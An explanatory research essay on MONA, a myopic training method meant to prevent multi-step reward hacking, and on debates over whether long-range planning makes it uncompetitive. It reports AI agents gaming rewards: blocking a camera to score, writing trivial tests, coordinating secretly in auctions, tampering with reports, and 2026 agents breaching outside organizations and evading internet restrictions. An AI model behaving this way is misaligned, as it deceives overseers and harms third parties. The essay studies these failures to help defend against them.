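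In practice m is unlikely to stay fixed, because training reinforces any action that raises the measured reward, however it does so. For the menu that hid the cancellation page, m was $11,000. Lindner told Filan that in the team's environments MONA performs worse only when judged by the observed reward. MONA's actual performance was much better, because the observed reward was wrong. He did not claim that MONA could match outcome-based training where the reward is well specified.

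Outcome-based training also can't learn from things the agent never tries. If a plan needs five unusual actions and the agent tries each of them 10% of the time, the whole plan comes up once in 100,000 attempts. An overseer who recognizes the first action as useful can reward it immediately. The agent will then take that action more often, which gives it more chances to try the second action after it. Lindner reported an effect like this in some of the team's experiments, where MONA made it easier to discover good initial steps. He agreed with Filan, though, that collecting approval probably takes more resources than MONA saves by not passing rewards back.

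Outcome-based training can miss a profitable plan, as it did in an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for every auction and, when it won, earned the difference between that limit and the price. Each was guaranteed to have the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so the best joint plan was to take turns winning for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary training to find this plan and MONA not to, but ordinary training missed it.

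The agents did explore coordination. Some told each other their limits openly, and others hid the information in the size of their first bid. Their rewards rose sharply when they coordinated, but training still settled on the same behaviour as under MONA, with each agent bidding up to its limit. The researchers attribute this to their learning setup, in which two agents were changing at once and episodes were much longer than in their other environments. So an incentive to learn a long plan doesn't guarantee that training will find it, even when the agents have already tried parts of it.

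### Counting a few steps of real reward

Developers can also combine approval with outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe *M*-step myopia, in which training counts the real rewards from M steps and leaves everything later to approval:

the real rewards from the next M steps + approval for where the agent then stands.

Training can count outcomes over M steps, a middle ground between MONA, which counts one step, and ordinary training, which counts the whole task. With monthly steps and M = 3, the owner of the subscription business would count three months of real profit towards the launch, then judge the business as it stood at the end of them. The owner would have to foresee nine months instead of twelve. However, any extra profit that a hidden cancellation page brought in during those three months would also count.

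The researchers tested different values of M in Camera Dropbox, a game played on a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole in the bottom-left corner and a camera that looks along the bottom row. The game ends when the camera sees a box fall into the hole, or after 50 moves. The agent scores 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and score almost 2. The intended reward gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, so the same agent would score about 0 under it.

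Approval came from a player that was optimal for the intended reward. The experiment imitated a worse overseer by adding random noise to the table of values behind that approval. Because the noise is in the table, the overseer keeps misjudging the same situations, so the noise is more like b than like luck.

A larger M made up for noisy approval but also made cheating more common. Even with a lot of noise, some values of M gave strong performance with no cheating. This is encouraging for overseers with poor foresight, but the researchers could find those values only because they knew what cheating looked like. A developer who saw only the measured score would tend to choose a larger M, because the cheating agents score higher.

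The largest safe M also depends on how long the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the larger M could be before cheating appeared. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers won't know the length of the shortest hack, so they have to guess conservatively.

The cutoff at M doesn't always block all influence from later rewards either. When M is more than 1, the reward for today's action depends on what the agent does next, and rewards from beyond M can have shaped that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues think this indirect influence is probably less harmful than optimizing for the later rewards directly, though they say its effect is hard to predict.

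Looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance, even with accurate rewards. In one three-step problem, an agent that counts one step collects 91 points and an agent that counts two collects −91, because the path that looks better after two steps is much worse after three. An agent that counts all three steps does at least as well as either.

Lindner told Filan about a similar compromise for real agents. Developers might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. He would choose the longest period in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. With hour-long steps, the agent could learn a great deal from outcomes within each step, and the overseer would have to foresee only what came after it.

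### A learned overseer with little training

The noise in Camera Dropbox was artificial. A real AI overseer would learn to judge from examples, and its mistakes might follow patterns that an agent could exploit. Heath tried learned overseers in the same grid, using simple classifiers trained to recognize intended behaviour and cheating.

| Training | Training steps | Cheated | Did the intended thing |
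|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | About 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The run with learned approval had about 0.15% as much training as the others. If a training step is one move in the grid, as it usually is in the software Heath used, its 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length games, which is very little experience for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the game.

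The run's classifiers were also weak, with only 512 examples to learn from. In about 88% of games the agent neither cheated nor finished the task, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The zero rate of cheating could mean that myopic training still prevents cheating when approval is imperfect, that the approval was too poor to teach the agent anything, or that the agent would have learned to cheat with more practice.

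Longer runs would distinguish between these explanations. If the agent reached 90% intended behaviour after a million steps, too little training would be the main cause of the low score. If it levelled off at 12%, the classifiers would probably be the cause. Most of Heath's configurations had only one run, so the 11.9% could be quite different in another run.

### Move 37

In Go, outcomes are easy to obtain and the reward is exactly right, so the game is a good place to look for what approval would miss. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

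This arithmetic may explain why outcome-based training can succeed where human judgement fails. Suppose a move raises the chance of winning by one percentage point and experts think it makes no difference. A game scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so σ is about 0.5 in an even game, b is 0.01, and outcomes become more accurate than the experts' judgement after 5,000 games with each move. A program can play that many games against itself, but people would not notice a difference of one percentage point among all the other reasons for winning or losing.

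The Go example also leaves out the main risk of learning this way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when people can't understand an agent's strategy, it may be a good one that nobody had discovered, or a bad one that takes the agent into situations where the reward is wrong. In Go the reward is never wrong, so a strategy that wins more games is always good. A strange business plan that raises measured profit might still be bad, because the measure can be wrong.

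Lindner and Filan disagreed a little about how many of AlphaGo's moves approval-based training would exclude. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate each move, which might let an agent learn some moves that no single expert would approve. Filan thought a top professional of the time might have valued move 37 highly, though a strong amateur would not. He added that modern Go programs rate move 37 as good but some of AlphaGo's other unusual moves as bad, so outcome-based training had also produced mistakes.

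Filan's proposed experiment would replace these guesses with a measurement. The new agent would learn only from a judge's estimates of who is winning, and the judge would be a program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, well below professional level. If those estimates correctly predict how often the amateur would win from each position, Farquhar and colleagues' result guarantees that the agent will be at least as good as the amateur. The experiment would show how much better than the amateur the agent becomes after one step of improvement.

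Stronger Go programs repeat the improvement many times. A search finds better moves than the program's neural network would choose by itself. The network then learns to predict those moves and the winner, and the next search uses the improved network. The judge gets better in every round because it learns from the results of real games, whereas Filan's version would keep the judge fixed.

He also suggested letting the amateur play out some moves before judging. Comparing that version with the basic one would measure how much simulation improves an overseer's judgments in a game where the simulator is perfect. Developers could then use each trained agent to upgrade the judge, to see whether repeated improvement works without learning from game results.

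Nobody seems to have published results from the experiment as of October 2026. Lindner called it a great proposal and thought someone could do it with existing open-source programs, though not as a DeepMind project for now. It would take considerably less computing power today than in AlphaGo's time. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the open-source program KataGo cut the computing power needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40.

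### Step-level rewards that still use later results

Many developers already reward language models for individual steps, but this doesn't make training myopic. Lindner told Filan that people who now use process supervision for reasoning models typically reward each step and still optimize the sum of the rewards. Their results therefore don't necessarily show how well approval competes with outcomes.

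| Training method | What scores a step | Does credit from later results reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | The result of the whole task | Yes |
| Step rewards, optimizing the sum | A judge, plus later rewards | Yes |
| Step scores calculated from results | How attempts from that step turned out | Yes, through the score itself |
| Human ratings of single chatbot replies | A person's opinion of the reply | Usually no |
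| MONA | The overseer's forecast of usefulness | No |

Farquhar and colleagues rule out step scores calculated from results, even if training optimizes only one step, because those scores already reflect the outcome. If an agent trained on such scores did well on long tasks, that would be evidence that detailed feedback helps, but not that foresight can replace outcomes. Training on ratings of single replies, which Lindner described as "kind of MONA already", comes closer to testing whether it can, but a single reply rarely requires a long plan.

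The experiment with tests is a direct comparison, because both agents received the same step-level rewards and only one had later rewards passed back. The score for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, which helps explain why scoring the tests didn't stop the ordinary agent from cheating. An agent that counts both could lose its entire score for the tests and still gain, if the share of tests its program passed rose by more than ten percentage points. It didn't have to lose any of that score, because trivial tests could be perfectly correct.

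Raising the weight on the tests would increase the penalty for bad ones but would not remove the reward for choosing tests that the program can pass easily. MONA removes that reward whatever the weights are, but it also prevents the agent from learning from later results which honest tests lead to better programs.

That drawback was hard to see in this experiment, because the model could already program. Gemini's developers had trained it heavily on similar problems, so the researchers gave both agents room to improve by telling the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without the instruction, ordinary training still taught the model to cheat, but the MONA agent didn't learn anything new. MONA's higher score on the held-out tests is therefore good evidence that it avoided a harmful strategy, but little evidence about whether approval can teach an agent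 skills that it and its overseer both lack.

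## Is long-range planning valuable enough to make myopic training uncompetitive?

An agent trained on approval may never learn some long plans that outcome-based training would find, but its developer loses little if those plans are rarely worthwhile. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that elaborate long-term strategies are worth much less than people assume, because the world is too unpredictable.

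Barak and Edelman were responding to the fear that AI systems with goals of their own could take control from humanity. They argue that this would require two conditions. Somebody would have to build a powerful AI system with long-term goals, and in several important fields such systems would have to be the only powerful ones. Otherwise people could use short-term systems to compete and defend themselves. Barak and Edelman accept the first condition for the sake of argument and doubt the second. The second is also roughly what would make MONA uncompetitive, since a developer who avoided long-range optimization would then fall far behind.

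A goal counts as short-term here if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a piece of software or a design for a bridge. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

The argument's premise is that complex real systems become unpredictable beyond some finite horizon. Past that point, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone of modest ability using a simple rule of thumb. Superior intelligence should therefore give AI its largest advantage in work with a moderate horizon, such as engineering. If most of AI's value comes from such work, people using AI with short-term goals can rival a system that plans for the long term.

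### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI in its strategy. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some, but people choose. The adviser also has to explain how a decision would improve something people can interpret, such as revenue. For example, it might advise, "Sell this product at a loss to gain market share."

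An AI chief executive might choose a whole strategy for a company. The steps might not make visible progress, nobody could briefly explain why the strategy was good, and the benefits would arrive only if the company kept following it. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, made because the program has found a good answer to every possible reply. With 30 possible moves at each turn, six turns produce about 729 million lines of play, and the only full explanation of the sacrifice may be a tree of that size. The company would have to trust the AI blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so.

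An agent trained on approval is closer to the adviser, although it acts as well as advises. It can learn to sell at a loss if the overseer understands why market share will matter later, but it can't learn the equivalent of the queen sacrifice unless the overseer has some other reason to think the move is good.

An AI adviser can become the chief executive without anyone deciding that it should. The busy owner who copied the AI's estimate of 50 new customers formally made the final decision, but the AI had effectively made it already. Barak and Edelman's comparison holds only if the human leader can reject an explanation, not just sign the order.

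### Whether long plans can pay

Pinball shows how quickly prediction can fail. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. A player who already knows the position to within an atom can gain little more precision.

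But a pinball player can play well without predicting 12 bounces. A reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that good control usually means avoiding situations that would take genius to handle. The owner of the subscription business might sell annual contracts so that fewer customers can leave at short notice. An overseer can approve such a plan because it makes the future easier to predict.

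The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a more basic objection to Barak and Edelman's use of chaos. A chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds eventually loses all trace of where it started. For example, next year's weather will fall within the usual range whatever today's weather is. Wealth and technology have instead kept growing for a long time, and Kosoy thinks they are far enough from any physical limit to leave AI ample room for better long-term planning.

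Suppose one plan makes a business grow 1 percentage point a year faster than another, while luck typically moves the gap between them by 5 points a year. The advantage adds up every year, but good and bad luck partly cancel. Ignoring compound growth, the gap after T years is

T points from the better plan, with a typical error of 5√T points from luck.

After one year, luck is five times as large as the advantage. After 25 years they are equal, and after 100 years the advantage is twice as large as the luck. So the better plan is easier to recognize over a long period, if its advantage lasts and the luck in different years is independent.

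Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. He argued that simple rules capture the predictable part best, because complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise and the chaotic part is just noise over the long run. Kosoy would not accept this claim without a more rigorous version of it. She also noted that the world has both slow and fast processes, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to what should happen now.

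Kosoy's objection refutes the claim that unpredictability makes long plans worthless, though perhaps nobody holds so strong a view. It is a weaker objection to approval-based supervision, because an overseer can easily see why a long plan like reinvesting profits pays. MONA would be much less competitive only if the valuable plans were both long and too complicated to explain, and steady growth in wealth and technology is not evidence that they are.

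### Whether ability still helps at long range

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about ability comes from Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests to the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
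| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

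Paul Christiano thought this was the weakest part of their case. Experience also matters, companies don't always choose the best person, and a test score captures only some kinds of ability. Selection alone could explain the chief executives' modest scores. If a company picked the best of 1,000 candidates on the sum of ten equally important, unrelated traits, one of them test-taking ability, the winner would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the total but only about 1 on each trait. Test-taking ability would matter as much as any other trait, yet the new chief executive would score lower than the average doctor in the table.

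The table can even support the opposite conclusion. Among chief executives, scores rise from 0.4 to 0.85 as company size increases, so the companies with the most at stake have the most able leaders. The data also can't show what an advantage as large as AI's might eventually be would be worth, because no Swede has that large an advantage over other people.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more broadly that if the existence of chaos proved superintelligent planners impossible, it would also prove human planners impossible. It says the real question is whether people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world.

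The forecasting evidence suggests that greater skill still helps beyond a few months. Superforecasters were as accurate 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead, and Tetlock's nuclear specialists still beat the default rule at 25 years. This counts against any version of the premise that limits the useful horizon to months. It doesn't show that a much more capable AI would extend the lead by decades, and specialists predicting border changes did no better than well-educated generalists. Barak and Edelman are probably right that ability brings diminishing returns at some horizon, but their evidence doesn't show where that happens.

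### How short tasks lead to longer training

Barak and Edelman also expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives because long-term ones are hard to learn from. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. If 1% of steps lead to a dead end, an agent gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

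That obstacle has proved easier to reduce than it looked in 2022. A language model begins reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge, so it runs into fewer dead ends. If its chance of hitting one were 0.1% per step, it would get through 1,000 steps about as often as the first agent got through 100. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks longer than 100,000 tokens.

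Barak and Edelman's other reason was that models learn so much from predicting the next word. They estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens of training text would take one worker about 500,000 years to read. (They give 5 million years, apparently by mistake.) A model could therefore acquire most of its abilities from a short-term objective and still use them in long jobs.

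Barak and Edelman illustrate the safety of myopic training with an AI that writes software and earns a reward when its program passes some tests. If people later let it write the tests too, it might write a faulty one, accepting a low reward for that task so that it can collect easy rewards on later ones. Barak and Edelman consider this worry unfounded because training maximizes the reward for each task separately, so the AI never learns to give up reward on one task to gain more on another.

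Farquhar and colleagues later created almost exactly this situation in their test-writing experiment. The MONA agent behaved as Barak and Edelman would have predicted, but the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. So the argument is sound for training that really is short-term, but passing the reward back by even a single step removes the protection.

Christiano described how developers might make that change while trying to fix something else. For example, a business could judge AI-written code by reading it and the AI's explanation, but it learns more by running the code and seeing what users report in the first hour. If training rewards good results in that hour, it may also reward code that hides errors or interferes with the reports.

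Weeks later, the business discovers the trick, labels it as bad behaviour and trains the AI on the example. The AI may learn not to interfere, or it may learn to interfere only in ways that the business won't discover within weeks. In the second case, the business has lengthened the AI's horizon while trying to correct a short-term problem. Each later discovery can lengthen it again. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering of this kind would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time.

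Barak answered that a company would give separate AI systems separate jobs, such as writing code and finding bugs, and judge each by a simple measure, rather than use one AI to do everything and please the managers years later. For example, managers could check whether a proposed change makes the website respond faster by a stated amount, even if they can't follow the code. He also suggested keeping the AI "disinterested" in the code it writes for real use by not training it on the results.

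Christiano agreed that companies will probably divide up the work, but worried about what happens when the AI systems know much more than the people judging them. He compared those people to a layperson deciding an argument between two senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good today. People usually trust experts because they have watched the experts' advice succeed over many years, but a judge who has to decide today can't wait to see how the advice turns out.

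Another reply to Christiano was that a business has good reason to avoid an AI that cheats, just as it has good reason to avoid dishonest accountants. He accepted that the problem would cost the business something, but he thought retraining could usually remove a visible problem quickly, so businesses under competitive pressure might choose retraining over a slower solution.

Christiano's argument would hold even if planning more than a month ahead had no benefit, because developers would still be tempted to use later evidence to correct earlier training. Developers using MONA would avoid this only if they followed its rule even after learning that an approval had been wrong.

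### How much foresight today's work needs

Whether approval-based supervision can compete today depends more on the work people give AI agents than on ten-year strategies. The best-known measure of that work is the time horizon published by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

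METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected some recent values downward by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short. It published figures for another model in June but did not consider them robust.

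A time horizon measures how much work a model can complete, not how far ahead anyone has to plan or predict. These rough examples, which are not METR's, show how much the two can differ.

| Work | Time for a skilled person | When its quality becomes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a long manual | 16 hours | At once, page by page |
| Repairing a broken program | 4 hours | Minutes later, by running it |
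| Choosing how a program stores its data | 1 hour | Months or years later |
| Changing the price of a subscription | 1 minute | A year later |

An agent whose work consists of many small repairs could have a time horizon of a month and need very little foresight. No existing measurement of time horizons shows whether an agent can choose a good price.

An overseer may be able to see far enough ahead for many 16-hour tasks. If approval comes once an hour, a skilled programmer can often tell whether the last hour's work was a sensible step. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the MONA paper, suggested a similar approach for an agent that operates a computer. He would reward stretches of perhaps 100 basic actions instead of single clicks, and let the overseer see the immediate result of each stretch. The agent might sometimes follow a wrong link, but the overseer could then approve going back. Shah expected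 such an agent to be useful but took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

Some large jobs still rely on human direction. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) described an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This resembles Barak and Edelman's division of labour and suggests that some overseers already look at the work often enough to give approval along the way.

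Science doesn't divide so neatly into short tasks, though. Barak and Edelman class a scientific paper as a short-term product, but a commenter on their essay offered the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in mathematics, as a counterexample. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. An overseer judging Hamilton's early papers one at a time would have needed to recognize a promising programme years before it succeeded.

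The foresight needed could also grow quickly. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at roughly four months. If that trend continued, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in seven doublings, or a little over two years. Overseers would then have to approve parts of year-long projects, and they might struggle to see how the parts fit together even where each part's value was clear early on.

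MONA seems most likely to fall behind outcome-based training on tasks that are too long or strange for an overseer to judge but short enough to repeat thousands of times. A week-long engineering project in a simulated environment might be one. An overseer can often judge a four-hour repair, so outcome-based training has less to add there, although tests make its results easy to collect. For year-long business strategies, an overseer's approval is a weak guide, but outcome-based training has very few results to learn from.

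### What developers do and say

Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and they don't advise developers to use it on current systems. They think a lower score on the training reward is worth accepting when a system is strongly superhuman.

Soon after the paper appeared, somebody asked Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. He said it was difficult to speculate about this in public, but he thought he could probably suggest improvements to any leading AI company, even if the only aim was to make its systems more capable. A company's failure to adopt a method is therefore weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

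His more specific reason was that he saw little serious reward hacking of any kind at that time, let alone the multi-step kind that MONA addresses, so companies would have been making sacrifices to prevent a problem they hardly had.

The problem can also be hard to notice. The MONA team gave the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because this makes programs faster. When the programs later fail, the developers conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. They might notice that a MONA agent's code causes fewer failures, but only if they also tried one. In that case, MONA would have been competitive, but the usual training score would not have shown it.

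A company that waits until the problem is obvious before trying MONA may get poor results at first. The team told one critic that developers need practice giving forward-looking approval, and that without that practice MONA would perform badly when they needed it. This is a reason to experiment early, even for a company that doesn't plan to use the method yet.

As of October 2026, no company seems to have announced that it trains its most capable agents this way, though companies disclose few details about training. Much of the published research on long tasks still rewards earlier steps based on later results.

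### What the incidents of 2026 cost

Shah's observation that there was little serious reward hacking now looks dated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

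These incidents show that capable agents can pursue unwanted strategies over many steps, but not that passing rewards back through time caused the behaviour. Weak isolation and badly configured tests also contributed, and the agents may have acquired the relevant habits in several stages of training. Nobody has compared these agents with ones trained by MONA, which might have failed in the same way or in other ways.

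The incidents nevertheless disrupted the developers' training and release plans. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reports that the company dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

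This is some evidence about who would bear the losses from misbehaving AI, a question on which Christiano and his critics disagreed. Outside organizations suffered the break-ins, but the developers lost training time and a product launch. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer safer methods, but it may not be strong enough, since they bear only part of the losses and competitors can keep training while they pause.

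A rough calculation shows how these delays compare with a loss of capability. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week delay leaves a developer's agents with horizons about 8% shorter than they would have had without it. If MONA shortened horizons by 30%, it would set the developer back by about two months, which is longer than one two-week pause but shorter than five. The 30% is invented, because nobody has measured how much capability a frontier developer would lose by using MONA. The length of the delay from pausing is also unknown, since OpenAI said it would end its September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.
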